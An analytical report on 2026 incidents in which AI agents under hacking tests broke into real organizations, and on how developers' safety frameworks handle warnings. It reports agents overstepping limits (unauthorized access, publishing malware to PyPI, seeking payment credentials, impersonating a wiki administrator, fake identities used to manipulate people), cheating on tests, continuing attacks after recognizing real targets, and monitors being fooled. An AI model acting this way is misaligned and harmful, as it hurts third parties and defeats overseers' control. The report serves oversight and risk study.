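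The four-month estimate is for models in general, and the delay for replication may differ. In the Palisade experiment, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs, the same as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and Air and colleagues published on 7 May, so the delay was about two months at most. With 48 and 36 runs, though, either model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was far ahead of every open-weight model they tested, so the delay behind the best closed model was longer.

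Small models take even longer to catch up, which gives more warning before the ability reaches household devices. Anthropic's forecast uses this second delay by projecting from what a large open-weight model can do now to what a small one will do later.

The notice disappears if somebody steals or leaks a closed model's weights. It also depends on developers testing their models early and publishing worrying results promptly. A company that tests a model months before release could give the public more than four months' notice, but only if it publishes the result.

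How much a few months of warning would help depends on the defense. In that time, internet providers could prepare to notify owners of infected devices and restrict their connections to a short list of safe websites, as providers did against Mirai, a botnet that hijacked cameras and routers in 2016. Replacing the devices takes much longer. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on such devices, but some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with their debugging port open, and millions of hijacked boxes are already plugged in.

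## What evaluators had said before the incidents of 2026

AI agents broke into the computers of several real organizations in 2026, mostly while taking tests. Evaluators had published judgments about such agents beforehand, so we can compare what they expected with what happened.

### The forecasts of 2025

METR made the most explicit forecast. In August 2025, it concluded that models somewhat more advanced than GPT-5 were unlikely to become dangerous through "rogue replication", the threat of self-sustaining copies described earlier. On 19 November, in a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, METR extended this judgment to the models OpenAI was likely to develop over the next six months, provided that progress stayed on trend.

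The new model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR resampled its data to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates, projected them all forward, and took the level that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. At that level, agents would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as setting up a language model so that it keeps running when hardware fails. An agent would need to do something very similar to keep copies of itself running.

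METR also expected agents to do worse outside its tests. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine, and a rogue agent would have to evade the police and fraud investigators as well. METR therefore thought rogue replication was very unlikely within the six months.

The forecast of ability was fairly accurate. In June 2026, METR's usual method gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. That was still below the forecast's worst case for April, though the two other ways of treating the model's cheating gave horizons far above it. Anthropic's models, which the forecast didn't cover, were improving faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February. The judgment about replication held up too. No agent in the incidents described below set up copies of itself and paid for their upkeep.

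METR had not assessed the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It mentioned that agents might do harm without replicating, for example by sabotaging an AI developer's work, and said it hoped to write more about such dangers. The forecast was accurate about the danger it covered, but the incidents of 2026 arose from other dangers.

Anthropic did look at alignment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 28 October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged there to be a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, including the model copying itself out of the company and operating independently. They based their judgment on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of work on its own, couldn't reliably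 hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed the conclusion for all nine pathways but expressed less confidence in some of the reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognize tests without writing about it, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring.

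The claim about long tasks soon stopped being true of Anthropic's models. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test, and the runs in Anthropic's four known breaches each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Bowman and colleagues may still have been right about Opus 4, but the breaches show that an assurance based on a model's incompetence can quickly become outdated.

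METR's most useful advice to Anthropic was that a statement like "we found no concerning incidents" would be more convincing if the company put more effort into finding and documenting them. The January breach happened about three months later, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. In the meantime, Anthropic wrote a risk report on Opus 4.6 and METR published a review of it on 12 March, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but neither could take the breach into account.

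### The warnings of early 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI launched its first model that it treated as "High" in hacking ability, one level below the top of its scale. It chose this rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, the model would have to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to complete the whole attack 30% of the time. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% success rate would worry the owner of a similar network, since an attacker can usually try more than once.

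Besides these warnings about ability, evaluators were gathering evidence about propensity (what models tend to do), much of it as a by-product of ability tests. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it found many cases of cheating using an automated review of the model's reasoning. METR had already concluded that models that cheat this way know their users don't want it.

By May 2026, METR had collected enough cases of such behavior to call it routine. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases: 18 from METR's own ability tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that reported them anonymously. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

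The last and most specific warning came on 26 June, when METR published its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. Fifteen days later, the model took part in a real break-in.

### What happened

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face later attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an article by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The agents seem to have been looking for information about the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that an agent entered another outside system during the breach because that system hosted material related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. The access was unauthorized, but there is no sign that the agents were trying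 to get money or computers of their own.

Anthropic's models gained access to three organizations during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked login details that gave the model access to a security company's database. An early version of Opus 4.6 committed the fourth breach.

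On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. AISI also had an incident in its own testing, where it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If each of these actions occurred in a different run, about one run in six was affected. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), agents in AISI's tests created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people.

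Moody also describes how, in May, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They created an account with an administrator's name, but replaced one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

Most of these incidents involved only unauthorized access. The wiki agents acquired an account, and fake identities are a step toward acquiring more. The clearest case of resource acquisition is Mythos 5, which tried to get money as well as accounts.

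To publish its software, Mythos 5 had to create a PyPI account, which needed an email address, and many email providers required a phone number. The model tried to pay for a number by using login details for online payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency, but it obtained no money. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, the agent reached the real internet at about its 30th action and had decided to publish the package by its 69th. At around action 1,400, it uploaded the first malicious package that real machines installed, so roughly 70% of the run's 1,881 actions came between the decision and that upload. The agent then needed only about a hundred more actions to collect login details and use them against a real company.

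This fits the earlier finding that models get better at taking over computers before they get better at earning money. It also fills a gap in the laboratory studies of replication, none of which required an agent to pass an identity check. Here the check delayed the agent for most of the run but didn't stop it. One unplanned run isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and the model was trying to solve an exercise rather than build up resources for itself.

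### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three known breaches | April | Anthropic found it on 24 July and disclosed it on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth known breach | January | Anthropic found it in August | About 7 months |
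| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government received a report on 10 September | 84 days |
| Takeover of the German-language wiki | May | It became public in early September | More than 3 months |

Only the Hugging Face and Anthropic figures measure how long a developer took to discover what its own agents had done. The Medicare figure measures how long the government went without a report, and somebody else may have known earlier. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki long before the public did. Better detection would help developers discover incidents sooner, but it wouldn't make them disclose what they found.

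Hugging Face noticed the intruder itself and announced on 16 July that it had contained an autonomous agent. This was five days after the attack began and before OpenAI had traced the agents. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in its own case, and neither had noticed anything.

An earlier calculation assumed that owners would recover a stolen machine after 10 days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. These cases suggest that some intrusions go undetected for far longer, but they aren't a good guide to how long a rogue copy would survive. An agent that steals some data and stops within two days is much easier to miss than one that stays and runs a language model on the victim's hardware.

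Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. It found its first three breaches within a day. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intruder, Anthropic might not have looked until much later.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed Anthropic's four incidents, which occurred in seven of more than 141,000 runs. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 7% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe.

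Automated monitors do better, but one new type that Anthropic tested would have missed Mythos 5's behavior. These monitors read an agent's written reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, and Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated misled them too. Anthropic says that its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch this behavior reliably.

### Whether anyone had flagged the propensity

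Evaluators had warned about ability before the incidents. OpenAI's "High" rating came about five months before the Hugging Face attack, and AISI's result about three. The agents in that attack escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which took the kind of skill these warnings covered. Anthropic's models needed much less skill for their breaches, because they used weak passwords and other well-known openings. Claude Opus 4 had already taken full control of an easy target in every run when Air and colleagues tested it. Models had therefore been capable of breaches like Anthropic's for months or more before any harm occurred.

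The claim about propensity is only partly right. Before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had said publicly that agents routinely overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks. Breaking into a company to learn about a benchmark is a more extreme version of this behavior. Anthropic had also published milder examples. Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details in places it had no legitimate reason to look, and Claude Fable 5 had called price fixing unethical, then persuaded itself to do it in a simulated business.

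Nobody had warned that agents would go as far as they did. Anthropic admits that its audits before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible to solve within the permitted systems. Evaluators knew about this type of behavior but had not tested for it in the conditions that produced the most severe cases.

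Evaluators had also given general warnings about monitoring. IST ran exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants had to respond to a developer losing control of an AI system, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. In the spring of 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI agent and trying to defeat the company's monitors. METR reported that the researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, though they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

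METR's catalogue included a more reassuring observation, that routine monitoring could catch all 44 cases "if applied". None of those agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs. Anthropic's transcripts recorded everything the models did, but nobody was reading them, so this condition was not met. METR had also cautioned that companies might have missed much more severe incidents, and Anthropic had missed a serious one, the January breach.

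The weakness was in the test environments. Developers run hacking tests without the usual safeguards to measure a model's full ability, and Anthropic had considered such tests fairly low-risk because everything in them was supposed to be fictional. A misunderstanding with an outside partner then left its environments connected to the internet, which made the tests themselves a source of danger.

Containment failures don't explain every case, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took its unauthorized actions online.

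The warnings also came early enough for the response that was needed. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol came out fifteen days before the attack. That is far too little time to secure a data center against a foreign government, but a company can stop a test in an afternoon. Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations the same day it saw signs that its models might have reached the internet. A developer that had connected the known tendency to cheat with the known hacking ability could have checked its test environments in time, but nobody had decided in advance what a report of frequent cheating should trigger.

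### Evaluators told the agents to attack

Anthropic initially favored a more innocent reading of these incidents. In the three breaches it disclosed in July, evaluators had instructed the models to break into a target and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. The prompts did not limit where the models could look. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a real company's server would look much like part of the exercise. On this reading, the models did what they were asked, their evaluators had wrongly described the setting, and the incidents are weak evidence of what agents would do in ordinary use.

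A good deal of evidence supports this. Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. The internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. Axios corrected its story to say that Anthropic's models had not "escaped", because the connection was already open. Moody objects to the word "rogue" altogether because it attributes human motives to software and obscures more important issues.

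In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has since partly changed its mind. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and that the models had been reckless and biased in interpreting the evidence.

The most persuasive evidence comes from experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize these signs but mostly didn't while working on the task.

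Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behavior much more.

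Telling the model plainly that the server was live on the public internet did work. In those runs, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of which systems were in scope also helped, but their effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three turns since.

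The innocent explanation is also weaker for the other models than it first appears. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but continued the attack. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the transcript.

Both readings therefore explain part of what happened. The agents were attacking in the first place because of their instructions, but they kept going out of recklessness when the evidence changed. The wiki takeover is harder to excuse as an exercise gone wrong, since solving tasks together does not obviously involve impersonating an administrator.

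These experiments are limited because Anthropic was studying its own models, relied heavily on AI systems to classify the results, and could only approximate the original conditions. METR has agreed to investigate all four breaches independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

The size of the problem in newer models is uncertain for a related reason. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. It is hard to test whether an agent will harm real systems without giving it access to some.

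### What evaluators have found since October

METR now gives more attention to the dangers its 2025 forecast left out. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to examine incidents inside AI developers, whether the developers' agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Resource acquisition isn't one of the three headings, though METR still tests what individual models can do on their own.

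A warning about automated research may already have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

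If METR is right, the public learned of the crossing 113 days after the date in question. With capabilities doubling every four months, that delay would use up almost half of a fourfold buffer. An alert threshold is supposed to ensure that risk is still low when a model crosses it, so the buffer may have worked as intended. But even with extensive access to Anthropic's private data, METR could say only that a crossing was plausible, which leaves a developer to decide whether a possible crossing in July requires it to do anything.

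## How a warning enters deployment decisions

An evaluator can report that a model has plausibly crossed a threshold, but the developer usually decides whether to stop training the model or delay its release. The largest developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have written frameworks or policies that set out in advance how they will make this decision. Depending on the wording of these documents, the same warning might lead a company to add protection, run more tests or raise the threshold.

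### One alarm at Google

Suppose Google trains a model that is unusually good at hacking. Under version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, the model would go through these steps before its release:

1. Google tests the model, giving it tools and computing power like those that outsiders might add.
2. Google compares the results, along with expert judgment and other information, with an alert threshold slightly below the critical level.
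3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, consulting outside experts "as needed".
4. Google draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of protective measures, but if the risk seems acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include a change to the alert threshold.
5. If the model has reached the critical level, Google protects the weights against theft and adds safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring, identity checks and training the model to refuse harmful requests.
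6. Staff assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides whether Google may release the model.

The framework restricts much less of what Google does before a release. For hacking ability, Google requires adequate safeguards against misuse only before external release, not before its own staff use the model or train it further. If a model can greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers risky internal uses, because large-scale internal use of such models can be dangerous too (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It still doesn't cover further development. Google protects the weights in all these cases, but it can use less than the recommended security if that matches what other companies give similar models.

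A rule that takes effect at release would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins that happened during developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later testing that the safeguards the company already had on its released products, but wasn't using in the test, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

Google used to be more explicit about stopping development. In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google wrote that if a model reached the alert threshold before protection was ready, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as building more precise tests. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it wrote only that a response plan "may involve" such a hold. The passage on response plans in version 3.1 doesn't mention a hold.

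Anthropic's promises have changed in a similar way. In 2023, it promised to pause training if a warning came before protection was ready. It later promised to use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the required protection was in place. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause development even when its policy doesn't require it to. Both companies can still stop whenever they choose, but outsiders have less basis for predicting when they will.

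### The wait for the next test

In its 2024 framework, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to set the alarm to go off before a model came within a factor of six of the critical level.

In the worst case under Google's schedule, a model would fall just short of triggering the alarm in one test and have six times the effective compute by the next, which would put it almost exactly at the critical level. The schedule therefore depended heavily on the promise to hold back development. Anthropic's 2023 plan left a wider margin because it combined the same buffer with tests at every fourfold increase.

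Version 2.0 replaced the fixed interval with the word "regularly". Version 3.1 sets only one firm deadline for a full assessment, a new model's first external release, and exempts small releases to trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, Google first checks whether abilities have risen enough to justify another full assessment. Google says it also tests at other points in development "as appropriate", and more often if progress is fast. But a company following the same rule could train a model in January and delay the full assessment for almost six months, until just before a July release. If abilities double every four months, a fourfold buffer lasts eight months, so the delay would use up most of it.

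In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late because its staff had used the time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

Better elicitation is worth some delay, but probably not an extra three months between tests when progress is fast. With a four-month doubling time and tests every three months, the earlier calculation gave 2.7 months of notice. With tests every six months, the warning comes slightly late. Even if the extra time let evaluators eliminate understatement entirely, they would have only two months of notice.

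Even Anthropic, the company with the most explicit buffer, did not always know whether it had one. It admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the danger minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but expected that it might need such predictions later.

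### What became of resource acquisition

Google's 2024 framework included a critical level called "Autonomy level 1". A model would reach it if it could obtain resources without human help and then "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Read strictly, this definition excluded a model that runs its copies on stolen computers.

Google removed the level in version 2.0 and has not restored it. The critical levels in version 3.1 cover weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. A lower, "tracked" level covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to find and use details of its surroundings.

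In a footnote to version 2.0, Google explained the removal by saying that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of the ability called for no extra safeguards at release and only modest security for the weights.

The second reason is sensible if it is true, because a warning is useless if nobody would act differently after receiving it. But in February 2025, Google recommended the same modest level of security for models that could help with hacking or weapons. By version 3.1, it had raised its recommendation for both to a level meant to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. If Google had kept the autonomy level, it would presumably have reconsidered the security for that too.

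The first reason is only partly convincing. The misalignment section measures whether a model can evade oversight, and a model may be bad at that but good at making money. This matters most when a developer considers publishing a model's weights, since the people who download it may not oversee it at all.

OpenAI also once tracked this ability more closely. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, committed the company to using tests to track several categories of risk, including "Model Autonomy". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits that category. Self-improvement remains a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation is now a "research category", which OpenAI studies but has no separate thresholds for.

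OpenAI's 2025 framework defines resource acquisition in more detail than before, but a warning about it now has fewer consequences. Fortune (2025) reports that some experts praised the framework for its stronger emphasis on autonomous replication. For resource acquisition, Zvi's complaint in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks is more accurate.

OpenAI's reason was that its account of how replication would cause harm was not mature enough. OpenAI tracks an ability only if there is a plausible and measurable path from it to severe harm that people couldn't already cause with existing tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to reverse. Segerie argued that replication should be taken seriously because people may be unable to reverse it.

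OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The AI-enabled worms in GovAI's survey would not meet this definition, because their expected damage is tens of billions of dollars a year.

The definition of replication also excludes any agent that relies on an ability OpenAI already tracks. An agent that funds itself through sophisticated hacking would therefore count under cybersecurity. This division is reasonable if hacking comes first, as the evidence so far suggests. But an agent that funds itself through simple scams would count only under replication, and OpenAI's listed response to replication is to make it a tracked category. The company would then have to agree on thresholds and safeguards after the first signs of danger, which would delay its response.

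In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made early signs of autonomous replication a trigger for stronger protection. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the October 2024 version only notes in parentheses that replication may warrant attention. The post adds that Anthropic used to refer to "containment", which covers both theft by people and a model copying itself out, but now referred only to "security". The thresholds discussed in Anthropic's public log of later revisions concern weapons and automated AI research.

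All three companies demoted resource acquisition between October 2024 and April 2025, and METR gave replication a lower priority in the same period. Their reasons were defensible at the time, when few tests had shown agents copying themselves. But when Air and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 left a working copy in 81% of runs, Google no longer had a critical level that such a result could trigger.

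### What stopped work in 2026

Developers did stop or delay work several times in 2026:

| When | What the developer held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Incident: the attack on Hugging Face |
| July | Anthropic: all hacking evaluations | Incident: signs that its models had reached the internet |
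| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Incident: the attack on Hugging Face |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls, and Astra's release | Test: hacking ability |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | Incident: agents getting around limits on internet access |
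| September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Test: failure to stay within authorized limits |

Incidents prompted four of these seven measures, tests prompted two, and one followed both. No test of resource acquisition prompted any of them.

The causes of a slowdown are not always easy to separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* attributes the two-week pause to the attack, which fits OpenAI's later account.

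News agencies disagree about what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* relays OpenAI's statement that it paused to concentrate on safety despite the competitive disadvantage.

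Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to give itself more time to meet its safety standards.

Astra is the best evidence that a test can change what a company does. On 6 August, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the top level of its scale. The next day, the company paused work that didn't meet stricter controls and extended its monitoring, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also told the US government it would delay the release. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model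 two days later, initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The protection took about four weeks, but the alarm gave no advance notice, because the model that set it off already had the critical ability. The early warning had come in February, six months before Astra's result, when OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in hacking.

Six months of notice gave OpenAI enough time to protect its released product, and it strengthened its safeguards against misuse by customers with each release. But it defined stronger security requirements for its own research only in the weeks after the July attack, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for better isolation.

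### What "halt" meant

OpenAI's response to Astra was weaker than its 2025 framework called for. If a model had Critical hacking ability, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. When Astra appeared to reach it, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new controls, and said on 18 August that it would revise the framework.

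OpenAI arguably met the condition by specifying those controls on 7 August, in which case the rule required a halt of less than a day. Stopping all work on Astra until somebody had checked the controls would have fit the wording better, though OpenAI might reasonably have exempted the safety tests needed to judge them.

The new monitoring is a more lasting change. Before the summer, OpenAI did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't conclusively dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. If this works, an agent caught breaking into another company would run for about an hour after detection. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents.

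OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. That is a substantial amount, and a competitor may decide to do without the protection.

### Moving the threshold

Google can change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, which could correct a mistake or defeat the purpose of the alarm. Suppose the danger threshold is at tasks that take a human 80 hours and the alert threshold is at 20. A model reaches 20 hours, and the company decides it is still far from dangerous and moves the alert to 40. With a four-month doubling time and the other assumptions used earlier, the alert at 20 hours would have given 2.7 months of notice, but the one at 40 comes more than a month late.

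Now suppose the company learns that a model must manage 160-hour tasks to be dangerous. Moving the alert threshold to 40 hours then keeps the original fourfold buffer. A company that changes an alert threshold should therefore have to show that the danger threshold was wrong. Showing that the current model is harmless isn't enough, because models are supposed to cross the alert threshold while they are still harmless.

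A company can also change what the threshold means. In 2024, a model could reach one of Google's critical levels for AI research by, for example, making algorithms improve three times as fast. Version 2.0 changed the example to doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and version 3.1 gives no number, referring only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 2.0 also set a level for hacking that required cutting costs by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.1 replaces this with help sufficient to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

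Flynn and colleagues say Google's 2025 revision sharpened its definitions to focus on the most critical threats. The newer definitions may reflect harm better, since a tenfold cost reduction matters little if the attacks are trivial. But when a threshold has no number, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed it or whether the company has changed it.

Precise definitions can also delay a warning. One way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Outsiders could check this fairly well, but the faster pace must be sustainable for several months. OpenAI recognizes that this is a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent.

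Changing the tests raises similar problems. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks in its policy with new ones that it believed better measured the same standard, work that takes an expert 2 to 8 hours. It acknowledged that the old policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one participant compared the company's documents to find out whether it had moved its warning line. The participant concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, because it had never technically said that the original threshold was the warning line. If it takes a careful reader this much work to tell whether a threshold has moved, a company can move one with few consequences.

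New tests can also confirm an alarm. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. METR's advice to build better tests after an alarm worked here, partly because OpenAI kept its restrictions in place during testing.

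### When nobody can rule it out

A warning is hardest to act on when the evidence is ambiguous, which happens more often as models become too capable for their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have handled such cases differently. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, so it treated Astra as if it had.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, much like the one it would have had to produce if the model had crossed it.

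Anthropic's approach works well when the response takes little work, such as writing a report, because the company can prepare one for every strong model and avoid arguing over the threshold. But no developer will rebuild its data centers for every ambiguous result, so decisions about expensive responses still depend on the company's own judgment.

### Competition

The frameworks of OpenAI and Google take into account competitors that are less careful. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

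Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests and a competitor's stop 90%. OpenAI could lower its own to 91% and still have stronger safeguards than the competitor, but nine times as many harmful requests would get through. The condition about overall risk might rule this out, but OpenAI would decide whether it does. Google likewise considers whether similar models are already available with few safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk.

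The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because withholding a dangerous model may achieve little if anyone can download another. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer strongly influences everyone's safeguards.

OpenAI has since called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. To keep cautious companies from losing business, the proposal that RBC-Ukraine describes would require developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability. They would first have to show that they can monitor a model's behavior well enough.

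OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. This has some appeal for early warning, because prediction error falls smoothly and developers can forecast it before a training run. But perplexity doesn't measure whether an agent can rent a server or will respect the limits set for it. OpenAI acknowledges that measures of intelligence don't guarantee control, and it would combine perplexity with other tests.

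### What the law adds

Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework in its announcement of version 3.0, but legal duties now exist alongside such documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For California, OpenAI documents how it assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risks. For the EU, it publishes a summary of how it does the same for "systemic" risks and protects its models from theft. It also reports serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it.

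The legal framework covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas OpenAI's threshold starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's control, as well as autonomous conduct that would count as extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that stole computers on a large enough scale would meet this definition.

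Even so, a warning about resource acquisition would be unlikely to prompt much action on its own. OpenAI mentions this ability only as an example in its highest tier for loss of control, where a model can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". A model in that tier is also better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can escape monitoring. An agent could support itself well before it met that description. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and doesn't commit to any particular test of earning money or renting computers.

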